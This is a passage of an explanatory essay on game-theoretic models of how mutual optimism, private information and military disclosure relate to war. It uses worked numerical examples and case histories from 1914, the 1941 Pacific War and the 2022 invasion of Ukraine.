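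They also work out what would happen if A could always reopen talks after a refusal, as the image of a telephone hot line suggests. A could then keep its 0.8 forever by continuing to talk, so it would never concede anything. B would be left with 0.2, although it would get more by fighting. B's refusals would reveal nothing, because it would turn down inadequate offers whether it was strong or weak. In the original game, a refusal is informative because it starts a war that a weak B wants to avoid.

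That version gives A a veto over war, which is more than a telephone call would provide. A fairer test allows A one more offer after B refuses the first, and B can still attack if it dislikes the second. With the original two strengths and a belief of 0.5, the extra offer does not prevent the war. If refusing the first offer brought a better one, a weak B would refuse too. A would then learn too little from the refusal to justify a generous offer, so it would repeat the low one, and a strong B would attack. A last-minute call therefore helps only if A has some other way to distinguish a strong B from a weak one.

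Governments therefore try to prove their strength by doing things that a weak government would avoid, such as mobilising or making threats that would be hard to withdraw. Slantchev and Tarar count this costly signalling as a second way optimism leads to war. Each side thinks the other expects too much and takes a risk to correct that expectation. If both are very optimistic, both may go so far that neither can back down. An optimistic government may also prepare too few forces to make a strong opponent yield.

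### Whether one secret is enough

In their reply, *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), Fey and Ramsay accuse Slantchev and Tarar of defining optimism differently for the two sides. B counts as optimistic because it expects to do well in a war, but A does because it expects B to accept its offer. A also has no private information. Fey and Ramsay think two countries can be mutually optimistic only if each has private information, so they see only unilateral optimism in this model. They also report that giving A even a tiny amount of private information breaks the exact match between mutual optimism and war.

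The numbers above support the first complaint. At a belief of 0.5, A thinks it is more likely to lose a war than to win it, which is odd to call optimism. The second complaint is weaker. At a belief of 0.2, the two war payoffs add up to 1.04, so no division would satisfy both sides, although only B has a secret. Fey and Ramsay use this test for mutual optimism when the two sides bargain over terms, but they also require two secrets, which excludes such a case by definition.

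Fey and Ramsay's larger answer was to drop the assumption that war needs both sides' consent. They imagine two graduate students who share an office, either of whom can turn on the light. Someone who sees the light on with both students inside might think it takes two to turn it on, until they find another lit office with only one student in it. Fey and Ramsay argue that one side's optimism is likewise enough to cause war.

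This work has circulated as drafts, the first dated May 2011, a few months after Slantchev and Tarar's article appeared in the *American Journal of Political Science*. The second is the 2019 paper on reasoning about war. A companion paper, *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War*, deals with negotiated terms. The 2019 paper seems never to have been published in a journal, since Ramsay's list of publications gives neither a journal nor a date for it. The claims also became milder. The 2011 draft denies that mutual optimism is a valid explanation for war, while the 2019 draft finds only a "limited logical link" between leaders' beliefs and the outbreak of war.

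### Wars that either side can start

In both drafts, two countries divide the stake equally unless one attacks. Fey and Ramsay call a country optimistic if it expects more from war than from the settlement, judging only by its own private information. Their first example involves a new weapon, such as poison gas. Each country is equally likely to have gas it can use in an attack, gas masks but no usable gas, or neither. Each knows its own situation but not its rival's. The table shows a country's chance of winning.

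| Own position | Rival has gas | Rival has masks | Rival has neither | Average over all three | Average if the rival has no gas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Masks | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

Suppose fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.05. A country with gas and a country with masks both expect about 0.52 from war, slightly more than the 0.5 they get from peace, so both are optimistic. Yet in the only equilibrium, the countries that attack are exactly those with gas.

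A country with masks holds back because its decision matters only if its rival also holds back. If the rival attacks, war comes whatever the country does. A rival that holds back has no gas, so the masks give no advantage against it, and the country's chance of winning is 0.5, too low to make war worthwhile. The country was optimistic only because it might fight a rival with gas, and that war does not depend on its decision. By the same calculation, a country with gas has a 0.6 chance of winning, so it attacks.

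Two countries with masks are therefore both optimistic but remain at peace, so mutual optimism is not sufficient for war. If one country has gas and the other has neither gas nor masks, they fight even though only one is optimistic, so mutual optimism is not necessary either.

In the second example, war breaks out between countries that are both pessimistic. Each country has a hidden weakness with probability one third and is otherwise sound. Two sound countries are equally likely to win, as are two weak ones, but a sound country beats a weak one with probability 0.65. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A sound country puts its chance of winning at 0.55 on average, so it expects 0.45 from war and would prefer an even split, which gives it 0.5. A weak country expects only 0.3 from war.

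One equilibrium is peaceful, but in another every sound country attacks. A sound country that expects this reasons that its choice matters only if its rival holds back, and that a rival that holds back must be weak. War against a weak rival is worth 0.55, so it attacks. Two sound countries then fight even though each initially preferred peace. War breaks out in eight of every nine pairs, all except those in which both countries are weak.

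Each country, whether sound or weak, would be better off in the peaceful equilibrium than in this second one. If the two governments could agree on what to expect from each other, they would presumably choose peace. The example proves that pessimists can fight, but gives no reason to think they often do. The war in it resembles one that starts because each side assumes the other is about to attack, except that striking first brings no military advantage.

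Fey and Ramsay prove two general results about such games, leaving aside strategies in which a country chooses at random. If either country might be optimistic, every equilibrium carries some risk of war, because an optimistic country that was certain of peace would do better to attack. If neither country could ever be optimistic, a peaceful equilibrium exists, although other equilibria may exist too, as in the second example.

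The other result is that mutual optimism is never necessary for war in these games. In any equilibrium with war, some wars happen without it. If war happened only when both sides were optimistic, neither side could expect to gain by breaking the peace where it held, so their optimism would have to come from the situations in which they fight. Averaged over those situations, both would expect more from war than from the settlement, which the adding-up argument behind the 2007 theorem rules out. The result holds even if the sides are inattentive or habitually ignore bad news.

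The settlement in these examples is a fixed even split, so a government that feared an attack could not offer more to prevent it, whereas A could in the ultimatum game. Slantchev and Tarar gave only one side private information and let the other choose its offer, while Fey and Ramsay gave both sides private information and fixed the terms. Neither set-up covers the common case in which both governments have private information and can change their proposals.

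### An enemy with more than one reason to fight

The 2007 theorem relies on governments inferring a rival's strength from its willingness to fight. Debs points out in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis* (2022) that a government may also attack because its resolve is high, even if it expects to lose. An enemy that sees it preparing for war cannot tell whether the reason is strength or resolve, and so learns less about its strength.

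The earlier example, in which a strong army beats a weak one with probability 0.9, illustrates this. A has a strong army and offers B a quarter of the stake. Suppose A would have made this offer whatever its strength, so B learns nothing about A's strength from it.

If war costs every government 0.1, a weak B expects 0.2 from fighting and accepts. Only a strong B, which expects 0.6, refuses, so a refusal lowers A's expected payoff from war to 0.4, as before. A split of 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B would just satisfy both, so A's inference from the refusal makes a settlement possible.

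Now suppose that half of all governments care so much about the stake that the cost of war is close to zero for them. A weak B with this much resolve expects 0.3 from fighting, so it also refuses an offer of a quarter of the stake. After a refusal, A thinks there is a one-third chance that B is weak. It puts its own chance of winning at about 0.63 and expects 0.53 from war. If B is strong, it still wants at least 0.6, so no division can satisfy both. Both governments have drawn every conclusion they could from the other's behaviour, and they are still mutually optimistic.

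Debs adds that governments have reason to discount what their enemies say about the coming war. A leader fighting out of resolve will still predict victory, to protect his honour and encourage his troops. An enemy may even welcome the decision to attack if it helps justify plans of its own. Debs applies the argument to the July Crisis of 1914, in which he thinks Russia's leaders chose war out of resolve, with little confidence of winning.

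His solution works only if there is substantial uncertainty about resolve. If A had good evidence that B cared little about the stake, A would again read B's refusal as a sign of strength and lower its estimate of its own chances of winning.

### Different hopes of victory

Many wars begin between plainly unequal opponents. Russia, which invaded Ukraine in 2022, had about five times Ukraine's material capabilities in 2016, according to a widely used index. It is hard to see how both sides in such a war could believe they are stronger, but Debs (2024) argues in the working paper *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance* that each may see a different way to win.

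In his model, A is stronger than B and makes an offer. If B refuses, they fight a first round, which may end in a decisive victory or a stalemate. After a stalemate, A makes another offer, and B can again accept or fight. Each side has high or low capabilities and high or low resolve, and neither knows the other's. A decisive result is more likely when the two sides' capabilities are further apart.

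Debs assumes that capabilities affect the weaker side's prospects in war more than resolve does, and that the reverse is true of the stronger side. Under these and some further conditions, the model has an equilibrium that unfolds as follows:

1. A makes a harsh offer, whatever its own capabilities and resolve.
2. B accepts only if its capabilities and its resolve are both low. Otherwise they fight.
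3. If B survives the first round, an A with low resolve makes a generous offer that any B will accept. An A with high resolve makes a harder offer, which B accepts unless its capabilities and resolve are both high.

A hopes that B will collapse at once, so that it never has to make concessions. B hopes to survive and then find that A does not want to keep fighting. Suppose that A thinks there is a 75 percent chance that B has low capabilities. B would collapse in the first round with probability 0.8 if its capabilities are low and 0.2 if they are high, so A puts its chance of a quick victory at 0.65. B knows that its capabilities are high and puts its chance of surviving at 0.8. If it also thinks there is a 60 percent chance that A has low resolve, it puts its chance of surviving and then getting a good offer at 0.48. The two sides' estimates add up to 1.13, even though B has no doubt that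 A is stronger.

Debs calls this mutual optimism about the path to victory. He counts both defeating the enemy and getting the best peace terms available in equilibrium as victory, so his definition differs from the inequality, which adds up the two sides' expected gains. If their estimated chances of victory sum to more than 1, a settlement may still exist, because an offer after a stalemate may be worth much less than the whole stake. In the same equilibrium, the two sides can also be mutually optimistic in a more familiar sense, each overestimating its chance of winning the first round if that round is decisive. B learns nothing about A's capabilities from A's harsh offer, and B's refusal may come from high resolve.

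The paper also compares the two kinds of uncertainty in simpler versions of the model, where only B has a secret. Adding a second round does not change the risk of war if A is unsure about B's resolve, but it raises the risk if A is unsure about B's capabilities, and raises it more when A is the stronger side. A poorly armed B fears that it will not last long enough to win better terms later, so it will accept less now. This makes a low offer more attractive to A, so A is more willing to risk war if B turns out to be well armed. Debs illustrates the full model with the Pacific War between the United States and Japan.

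### Missing inferences and missing common knowledge

All of these models assume that governments draw inferences from their rivals' choices. The naive players in Marco Serena's 2019 paper do not, so they expect more from war than players who do.

Fey and Ramsay's two examples suggest that such naivety can make war more or less likely, depending on whether a government fails to learn from a rival's readiness to fight or from its restraint. In the gas example, naive countries with masks would attack along with those that have gas, and war would break out in eight of every nine pairs instead of five. In the example with the hidden weakness, naive countries would never attack, because each prefers peace given its own information. Sophisticated countries may attack, because they infer that a rival that holds back must be weak.

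Common knowledge, which Thomas Chadefaux took up in 2018, can be missing even when both sides know the military facts. Suppose, using the ultimatum game's numbers, that B is strong. A's spies have discovered this, but A has kept the discovery secret, so B still thinks A believes B is weak. If A did believe this, it would expect 0.5 from war and concede at most 0.5. B expects 0.6 from war, so it sees no point in bargaining, and if making a demand would lose it the advantage of surprise, it attacks without warning. But A actually expects only 0.2 from war and would have conceded up to 0.8. Both governments know that B has a 0.7 chance of winning, and they fight because B is wrong about what A knows.

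### Definitions and behaviour

Slantchev and Tarar's dispute with Fey and Ramsay is partly about wording, although Slantchev and Tarar deny that it is "a matter of semantics". In the ultimatum game with a belief of 0.5, everyone agrees that A makes the low offer, that a strong B attacks, and that A would have avoided the war if it had known B's strength. Slantchev and Tarar call this mutual optimism. Fey and Ramsay call it unilateral, because only B has a secret. By the inequality it is not mutual optimism either, because a deal exists that both would prefer to war. The choice of label doesn't change any prediction about what the two governments will do.

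The two sides also disagree about what counts as a cause. Fey and Ramsay ask whether mutual optimism is necessary or sufficient for war. Debs replies that scholars accept private information and commitment problems as causes, though neither is both necessary and sufficient. He proposes that a cause need only make war more probable. By that standard, even the gas example gives mutual optimism more support. War breaks out in three of the four pairings in which both countries are optimistic, in half of those in which only one is, and never when neither is. But every one of those wars involves a country with gas, so the pattern does not prove that the second country's optimism makes war any more likely.

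Other disagreements are about how governments behave. One is whether a government that would rather settle on the eve of war can do so on its own, or must first satisfy an opponent who is free to attack. Another is how much a government learns from its rival's readiness to fight. It learns a great deal if only strong countries are ready, less if resolve or bluffing could also explain the readiness, and nothing if it never considers why its rival is ready. Records of real crises can provide evidence on both points, since they sometimes show whether a government improved its offer after a refusal and how its ministers explained the enemy's mobilisation to one another.

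## What theory says about disclosing military strength

Van Evera ends his chapter on false optimism in *Causes of War* (1999) by recommending transparency. If false hopes of victory or of a war with few losses lead governments to fight, he reasons, then "anything that makes the world more transparent will reduce the risk of war". Governments that could foresee the results would fight only the wars that improved their situation, and few wars do that for both sides. He therefore considers secrecy and deception bad policies and favors open disclosure.

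In the rest of his book, Van Evera argues that governments also go to war because they think that striking first gives an advantage, that conquest is easy, or that their own power is about to decline. He says these conditions are rare but governments often believe they exist, so the better information that openness provides should reduce fear as well as optimism.

When the danger is real, however, disclosure reveals it. In the earlier commitment problem example, A would win a war today with probability 0.4 and next year with probability 0.8. If A's growing strength comes from a secret weapons programme, B has no reason to hurry until it learns of the programme, at which point it may do better to attack immediately than to wait.

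Disclosure can also remove caution. Van Evera thinks that governments at peace overrate their rivals more often than they underrate them, and he cites Britain's naval panics in the nineteenth century and American fears of a Soviet lead in bombers and missiles. He believes such pessimism makes governments more hostile but increases their caution even more.

Suppose B holds 0.2 of a stake worth 1, puts its chance of winning a war at 0.25 and would lose 0.1 by fighting. It expects 0.15 from war, so it accepts its current share. If A reveals its arsenal and B learns that its chance is really 0.5, B will expect 0.4 from war and demand at least that much. A settlement is still possible, because the two sides' estimates of their chances now add up to 1 and both want to avoid the costs of fighting. But A must now give up at least 0.2 to keep the peace, when before the disclosure it had to give up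 nothing.

### Why governments do not simply tell each other

Fearon argued that private information can cause war only because governments also have a motive to misrepresent it. In the ultimatum example, a strong B expects 0.6 from war and a weak B expects 0.3. If B could announce its strength before A made its offer, and A believed the announcement, A would offer 0.6 to a B that claimed to be strong and 0.3 to one that admitted to being weak. Every weak B would then claim to be strong and gain 0.3 by lying.

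A can work this out, so it ignores the announcement. If A initially thought B was equally likely to be strong or weak, it still does, and it still offers 0.3. If B is strong and truthfully said so, it gets the same offer as a weak B that lied, and it attacks.

To convince an opponent that it is strong, a state has to do something that a weak state could not copy. Slantchev suggests holding military exercises, because badly trained troops would perform poorly in them, and debating the budget in public, because that would reveal any opposition to the government's policy. A government can also show where its troops are and how it has equipped them. Resolve and morale are harder to prove because there is less to show.

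A government that can prove its strength may still prefer to hide it. Slantchev's example is China's entry into the Korean War in 1950. After American forces defeated North Korea's army in the South, American leaders wanted to know whether China would fight if they invaded the North. They looked for troop movements from the air, watched Beijing for preparations against air raids, and asked allies with links to China what they thought. They found nothing and concluded that China would stay out.

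China was moving more than 300,000 soldiers into Korea in secret. The soldiers marched only at night, and officers had orders to shoot anyone who broke cover by day. Slantchev believes that the Americans would not have invaded the North if they had seen this army. But China had no air force to protect the army, and talks with Stalin about air cover had stalled. If China had revealed its troops, the Americans might have backed down, but they might also have bombed the troops.

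Nobody can test what the Americans would have done. They were mistaken, but their reasoning would have been sound if a strong China had wanted to show its forces. A government's silence about its forces is good evidence of weakness only when strong governments gain more by displaying theirs than by surprising the enemy.

### Who gains from disclosure

Now suppose a neutral inspector, whom A trusts, finds out whether B is strong and tells A. A then offers 0.6 to a strong B and keeps 0.4, or offers 0.3 to a weak B and keeps 0.7. B accepts either offer, so there is no war.

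If A initially thinks B is equally likely to be strong or weak, it expects 0.45 without the inspector and 0.55 with the inspector. The gain of 0.1 is the combined cost of a war, 0.2, times the one-half chance of war that the inspector removes. A gets all of the gain because a strong B gets 0.6 whether it fights without the inspector or settles with the inspector, and a weak B gets 0.3 in both cases.

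| A's belief that B is strong | Chance of war without disclosure | A's payoff without disclosure | A's payoff with disclosure | Weak B's payoff without disclosure | Weak B's payoff with disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

In the bottom row, A's belief is above the threshold of 0.6, so without disclosure A makes the generous offer and there is no war to prevent. Inspection only lets A offer less to a weak B, which had been getting 0.6 because A feared it might be strong and now gets 0.3. A weak B therefore has good reason to keep inspectors out, and its refusal does not mean that it is planning a war.

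B never gains from disclosure in this example, because A makes the only offer and so keeps the whole benefit of avoiding war. If the two sides split that benefit evenly, a strong B would get 0.7 from a settlement, compared with 0.6 from war, and would want to prove its strength. A weak B could not then hide its weakness by refusing inspections, because once every strong government lets inspectors in, A can assume that any government that refuses is weak.

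### Inspections that help an attacker

The inspector in this example told A only whether B was strong, but real evidence usually contains more. Suppose A will believe only its own inspectors, and while counting B's missiles they learn where the missiles are. With a list of sites, A could reduce a strong B's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.65. B would then expect only 0.55 from war, so A would offer only that much.

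A strong B does better to refuse the inspection, reject A's low offer and fight, which gives it an expected 0.6. A would rather pay B the full 0.6 and keep 0.4, since it expects only 0.2 from the war. It could promise B that amount before the inspection, but once its inspectors have the list, A has no reason to keep the promise. Disclosure has therefore created a commitment problem. If the two sides split the benefit of avoiding war evenly, B could tolerate more exposure and would accept any inspection that lowered its chance of winning by less than 0.1.

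Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's theory of arms control, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), centers on the conflict between verifying an agreement and protecting military secrets. Two rivals could both save money by agreeing to build fewer weapons, but each needs to know that the other is complying. Inspections thorough enough to detect cheating may also reveal information that would help the other side attack. The rivals can make a deal only if some level of inspection would satisfy each side that the other is complying without making either too vulnerable to attack. Coe and Vaynman argue that often no such level exists.

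Their argument is about agreements to limit weapons, whereas Van Evera wanted to correct false hopes, which can take less evidence. To discourage an overconfident state A, state B has to show that it has at least a hundred missiles, which it can do by parading them through its capital. To show that it is keeping to a limit of a hundred, B has to prove that it has no others hidden, and A's inspectors may need to search the whole country. A government can therefore deter a rival with a partial display that would be useless for arms control. But if a government's strength depends on surprise, as China's did in 1950, even a partial display would weaken it.

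Some weapons programmes are easier to monitor than others. In *The Manhattan Trap*, an essay against racing to build superintelligent AI, Katzke and Futerman (2024) write that verification has succeeded when the forbidden activity was easy to distinguish from civilian work and was not part of the wider economy. Inspectors then have fewer places to search and see less of what the agreement doesn't cover.

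### When only one side learns the truth

In the examples so far, only B had a secret, so once A learned it there was nothing left to disclose. If both sides have secrets, openness by one may not be enough to prevent war. In the earlier example, two governments have strong armies and neither knows the other's strength, so each puts its chance of winning at 0.7. If fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.05, each expects 0.65 from war.

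Suppose B shows its army to A. A now knows that the odds are even and expects 0.45. B has learned nothing about A, so it still expects 0.65 unless it can infer A's strength from A's behaviour. The two expected payoffs add up to 1.10, still more than the whole stake. A settlement becomes possible only when A shows its army too, which lowers the total to 0.90.

Fey and Ramsay (2011) add that if two countries are both optimistic and only one becomes fully informed, war must follow, even if they would have stayed at peace had neither been informed. The paper gives no separate proof, but its gas example illustrates the reasoning. In that example, the peaceful terms are a fixed even split, war costs each side 0.05, and a country attacks only if it has gas. Two optimistic countries with masks stay at peace because each infers from its rival's restraint that the rival has no gas.

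Now suppose that country 1 learns exactly what country 2 has, and that country 2 knows this. If country 1 has gas and sees that country 2 has masks, it no longer attacks, because it would win with a probability of only 0.3. Country 2 can therefore no longer conclude from country 1's restraint that country 1 has no gas, so it returns to its original estimate of a 0.57 chance of winning. That makes war worth about 0.52, more than half the stake, so country 2 attacks. If country 1 also has masks, it knows that the odds are even and would prefer peace, but country 2 attacks anyway.

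The same calculation for all nine pairings gives the following results, if countries attack only when they expect to gain by it.

| Who is fully informed | Pairings that end in war |
|---|---|
| Neither country | 5 of 9 |
| Country 1 only | 7 of 9 |
| Both countries | 4 of 9 |

The argument works for any game of this kind. A fully informed country attacks only when the odds are well in its favour, and its rival should fear those cases most. If the informed country holds back, its rival can rule those cases out. A rival that was already optimistic then becomes more so, which encourages it to attack. In the dice game, by contrast, an opponent's willingness to play was bad news.

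Fey and Ramsay's result depends on the peace terms being fixed. If country 2 has masks, it expects about 0.52 from war, so country 1 could avoid war by offering it slightly more. Country 1 would keep nearly 0.48, and it expects at most 0.45 from fighting. The fixed terms also explain the four wars that remain when both countries are fully informed, since the weaker country in each would willingly give up part of its half if the rules allowed it. The danger is therefore greatest when the countries cannot compromise, or when a government cannot offer concessions quickly enough.

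### Better knowledge of one's own stakes

Governments may also be unsure how much they want what they are fighting over. In *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, Sorokin and Winter (2026) study what happens when governments find out. In their model, a government learns about its own stakes but not about relative power or its rival.

Sorokin and Winter model two governments in a confrontation that becomes more dangerous the longer it lasts. Each decides how far to go before giving in. The one that concedes first gets a payoff of 1, and the other gets 1 plus whatever it gains by prevailing. Neither controls when disaster strikes, and if it strikes before either concedes, both get nothing. Sorokin and Winter define "peace" as one government conceding before disaster strikes.

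Suppose that prevailing is worth either 0 or 1 to each government, with equal probability and independently of its worth to the other. If neither government knows its own gain, both act on the average of 0.5, and the probability of peace in the model is 0.8. If each knows its own gain, at least one has nothing to gain in three of the four pairings, and it gives in at once. In the fourth, both hold out for longer, and the probability of peace is two thirds. The overall probability of peace rises to about 0.92.

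Learning what prevailing is worth makes some governments more stubborn and others less so, but the net effect favours peace because one concession is enough to end the confrontation. Sorokin and Winter prove this for any two rivals in symmetric positions, as long as better information does not change what they expect to gain on average. Better information also raises both governments' expected payoffs. The effect can be large when there is much to gain. If the gain can be anything from 0 to 10, with every value equally likely, full knowledge on both sides raises the probability of peace from 0.29 to 0.53.

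Improving only one government's knowledge also helps if the two start out symmetric and the improvement is small. Its first-order effect, which dominates for very small changes, is exactly half that of improving both governments' knowledge. Sorokin and Winter have not proved that a large one-sided improvement helps, but they found no counterexample in numerical searches.

When one government is better informed than the other, even a small improvement in one side's information can make disaster more likely. In one example, gains range from 0 to 1. One government knows exactly what it would gain, while the other knows little more than the average. The poorly informed government gives in almost immediately to most opponents, so the probability of peace is above 0.9999. If it learns more about its own gain, the risk of disaster rises, and if it becomes as well informed as its rival, the probability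 of peace is only 0.87. The initial probability of peace is very high only because one government nearly always backs down, which is not a good outcome for both sides.

In this model, hotlines and early-warning systems do not change the probability of peace if they only make disaster less imminent. Governments respond by escalating further before they concede, which exactly cancels the benefit. Such measures may still help in ways the model leaves out, such as by making negotiation easier.

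Sorokin and Winter's result supports a government working out for itself what a disputed territory would be worth after paying to take and hold it. They point out that this is "not the familiar transparency argument", and it would be wrong to cite their result in support of opening arsenals to inspection. The result does not extend to facts that matter to both sides, such as how much oil a contested field contains. Relative strength is such a fact, since whatever raises one side's chance of winning lowers the other's.

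### When disclosure should help

According to these models, disclosing military strength should reduce the risk of war under the following conditions:

- **At least one side would otherwise fight or take a gamble on war.** If A is already making a generous offer, disclosure only changes who gets what.
- **The disagreement comes from hidden facts.** An inventory of weapons will not change the mind of a leader who dismisses bad news, or of one who draws different conclusions from the same evidence.
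- **A weak government could not produce the same evidence.** Otherwise its rival has no reason to believe it.
- **The evidence does not help an attacker much.** A strong government will keep its secret if disclosure would cost it more in war than it could gain from a settlement.
- **Both sides disclose what matters, or the better-informed side can offer new terms.** When the terms are fixed, informing only one side can start a war.
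- **Each side knows what the other has learned.** As Chadefaux's argument implies, B may attack a rival that is ready to concede if it does not know that A has discovered its strength.
- **The terms can change to reflect the true balance of power.** A government that discovers it is stronger than it thought may demand more, and peace then depends on its rival's willingness to give it more.
- **The facts do not reveal a large shift in power that is still to come.** A government that learns it is about to become much weaker may choose to fight while it still can.

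## Case histories of what leaders expected on the eve of war

To judge whether disclosure could have prevented a particular war, we need to know what each government privately expected, why, and whether both would have accepted some settlement if they had known more. Minutes, staff papers and diaries sometimes record the expectations, but whether the governments would have settled is always partly guesswork.

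Historians have read the governments' own papers on the July Crisis of 1914 and the Pacific War of 1941. Outsiders studying Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, or the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, mostly have to rely on speeches, leaks and the way each side fought.

### The Balkan crises of 1912 and 1914

According to a HistoryNet essay on 1914, "Everyone, naturally, went to war in the expectation of victory". Van Evera (1984) argues in *The Cult of the Offensive* that in the decades before the war, European armies adopted offensive doctrines, while politicians and the public assumed that the attacker had the advantage. He considers this belief, which could produce such confidence in victory, a principal cause of the war.

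Belief in the advantage of attacking can cause a war even between governments that agree about how a war would go. Suppose both think that whoever attacks first has a 0.7 chance of winning, and that each side would lose 0.1 of the stake's value by fighting. Each then expects 0.6 of that value from a war that it starts, so no division of the stake could satisfy both. Debs points out that first-strike advantages work much like commitment problems. Letting the governments inspect each other's arsenals would not remove this danger, because both would have to learn that attacking is harder than they think, and neither is hiding that from the other.

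However, 1914-1918-online's *Imagined War* describes bleak forecasts by some military leaders and theorists before 1914. One of them, Ivan Bloch, expected a catastrophe that would destroy every existing political organisation.

Debs thinks that Russia's leaders fought out of resolve and doubted they would win. Ronald Bobroff, in a chapter of *The Outbreak of the First World War* (2014), argues instead that they believed Germany was manipulating Austria, and that they mobilised the army to deter both powers and protect Russia's prestige, which raised the risk of a war they did not want.

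If Bobroff is right, Germany mistook a deterrent for a decision to fight, and a compromise that spared Russia's prestige might have been enough to avoid war. In Debs's account, Russia was more willing to fight, but resolve alone cannot eliminate the bargaining range if the two sides agree about the odds. Suppose Russia put its chance of winning at 0.4 and Germany put its own at 0.75, so the two beliefs exceeded 1 by 0.15. If war would cost each side 0.1, a settlement exists. If Russia cared so much about the stakes that its cost was close to zero, no settlement exists. Debs's explanation therefore still requires a confident Germany, and by the inequality this would be mutual optimism even though Russia expected to lose.

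Debs reports that Russia's French allies and German enemies both celebrated when it ordered general mobilisation. Fey and Ramsay's reasoning implies that the Germans should have taken the news as a sign that Russia was stronger than they had thought. Debs replies that German and French leaders cared more about the justification the mobilisation gave for their own offensive plans. But the celebrations are weak evidence of optimism, because German leaders who wanted to fight before Russia grew stronger would have welcomed the news even if they had thought the odds were poor.

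In *Better Now Than Later*, Snyder (2014) asks why all the continental great powers considered 1914 a favourable moment for war. If waiting would have cut Germany's chance of beating Russia from 0.55 to 0.45, it would have raised Russia's by the same amount, and Russia should have wanted to wait. Two enemies can both think delay will hurt their chances only if they disagree about how the balance of power is changing. Better information about each other's armaments might have resolved that disagreement.

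But delay can also make a later war worse for both sides. A government whose public supports it in one quarrel may doubt that it will have the same support in the next, and its enemy may have the same doubt. Both could then be right to prefer war now. According to SIWPS's *Jack Snyder in International Security on the Origins of World War I*, Snyder himself argues that alliance anxieties and domestic politics shaped each power's calculations.

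Europe had come through a similar crisis less than two years earlier. A speaker in Carnegie Council's *Was World War I Inevitable?* recalls that the Balkan wars of 1912 and 1913 led many people to talk of a general war, but it did not come. At the beginning of 1914 Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, thought international affairs were calmer than they had been for many years.

In early December 1912, Britain told the German ambassador that it could not tolerate the crushing of France. On 4 December Grey added that Russia could not accept another humiliation like the one over Bosnia in 1909, and would fight if Austria attacked Serbia. He also told the Russian and French ambassadors where Britain stood. According to Cambridge Blog's *Beginning the Great War* (2014), the Kaiser responded by meeting with his top generals and admirals, and they decided to withdraw support that Germany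 had promised Austria.

Britain revealed what it would do, and Germany changed course, although the offensive doctrines Van Evera describes were already widespread. Blainey's argument predicts this outcome, since he counted the behaviour of outside nations as part of relative strength. Some historians, however, think the meeting only postponed the war. Germany did back Austria in July 1914, nineteen months after hearing Grey's warning about Russia and Britain's about France.

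Germany's leaders may have doubted that the warnings still held, or believed them and accepted the risk. Scholars were still debating the war's origins in the 2017 forum *New Light on 1914?*, to which Jervis and Trachtenberg contributed. Either way, Germany's leaders already had information about their rivals' intentions. A new and unmistakable British commitment might have helped, but only if they were still willing to draw back.

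Nobody knew how long and destructive the war would be, so nobody could have disclosed it. According to HistoryNet's essay, it is impossible to know whether leaders would still have fought had they foreseen the destruction. But that foresight would have widened the range of settlements both sides preferred to war, even if both still expected to win.

### Japan's decision to attack in 1941

Japan's leaders knew that the United States was much stronger. By 1940, Debs reports, the American economy was 4.3 times the size of Japan's, and American military capabilities were about four times Japan's. Before a conference with the emperor on 6 September 1941, Japanese officials wrote that it would be "well-nigh impossible to expect the surrender of the United States". They hoped instead for a great change in American public opinion, which Japanese victories to the south or a British surrender might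 bring about.

In Debs's reading, Japan hoped to win by making the war so painful that the Americans would offer terms, while the United States hoped to win by destroying Japan's capacity to make war.

His evidence is better for Japan than for the United States. Officials wrote the Japanese paper for their own government three months before the attack on Pearl Harbor. For the American side, he quotes Roosevelt's remarks at the Casablanca conference of January 1943, where the president called for unconditional surrender, and a statement from October 1944. Both date from well after the attack, so they show what the United States wanted from a war it was already fighting, but are little evidence of what it expected in November 1941, when it might still have made a better offer.

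The political scientist Kai Quek draws a different conclusion from the archives. He argues that the American oil embargo made Japan's leaders fear national decline, and that the war resulted from a commitment problem. Japan depended on imported oil, so its fleet and army would weaken as reserves ran down. The United States could have offered to resume sales in return for concessions, but it could not have bound itself to keep selling once Japan had given up its gains. Several scholars whom Debs cites likewise argue that Japan's leaders recognised the long odds and fought because they expected Japan to decline otherwise, though others blame excessive optimism.

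These explanations are compatible, since Japan's leaders could both fear decline under peace and hope to exhaust the Americans in war. Suppose a good settlement was worth 1 to Japan, defeat 0, and peace on American terms only 0.1, once its leaders allowed for the weakness that would follow. If they saw a 0.25 chance of forcing a good settlement, and losses from fighting took away 0.1, war was worth 0.15 to them, and they would fight even though they expected to lose. If they had seen only a 0.15 chance, war would have been worth 0.05, and they would have given in. A declining state therefore needs some hope of success to fight, but that hope can be fairly small.

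Better information about American industry would have changed nothing, since the Japanese already knew how large it was. Evidence that the Americans would fight to the end might have mattered more, but the United States would have struggled to provide it before Pearl Harbor, because much of the American determination came from the attack itself.

Japan's leaders also remained hopeful after years of military setbacks. Debs notes that in the summer of 1944 the military leadership still wrote of making the enemy "lose the will to fight". In June 1945, when the cabinet agreed to ask the Soviet Union to mediate, three military members of its inner council argued that heavy American losses in an invasion would bring better terms. These were internal discussions, so the optimism was probably sincere.

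By then the Americans knew what Japan hoped for, because they were reading its diplomatic cables. They still did not offer the terms Japan wanted. Japan surrendered in August, after two atomic bombs and a Soviet declaration of war. The historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa, whom Debs cites, thinks the Soviet declaration was the greater shock, because it ended any hope of a negotiated settlement.

### What Moscow and outside analysts expected in Ukraine

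In February 2022, as Debs summarises, most analysts predicted that Russian troops would soon capture Kyiv and that the Ukrainian army would collapse. Vladimir Putin spoke of his compatriots' "invincible force". Volodymyr Zelensky answered that Russia would have to contend with the strength of an indomitable Ukrainian people. The attack on Kyiv failed, and two years later the war was at a stalemate.

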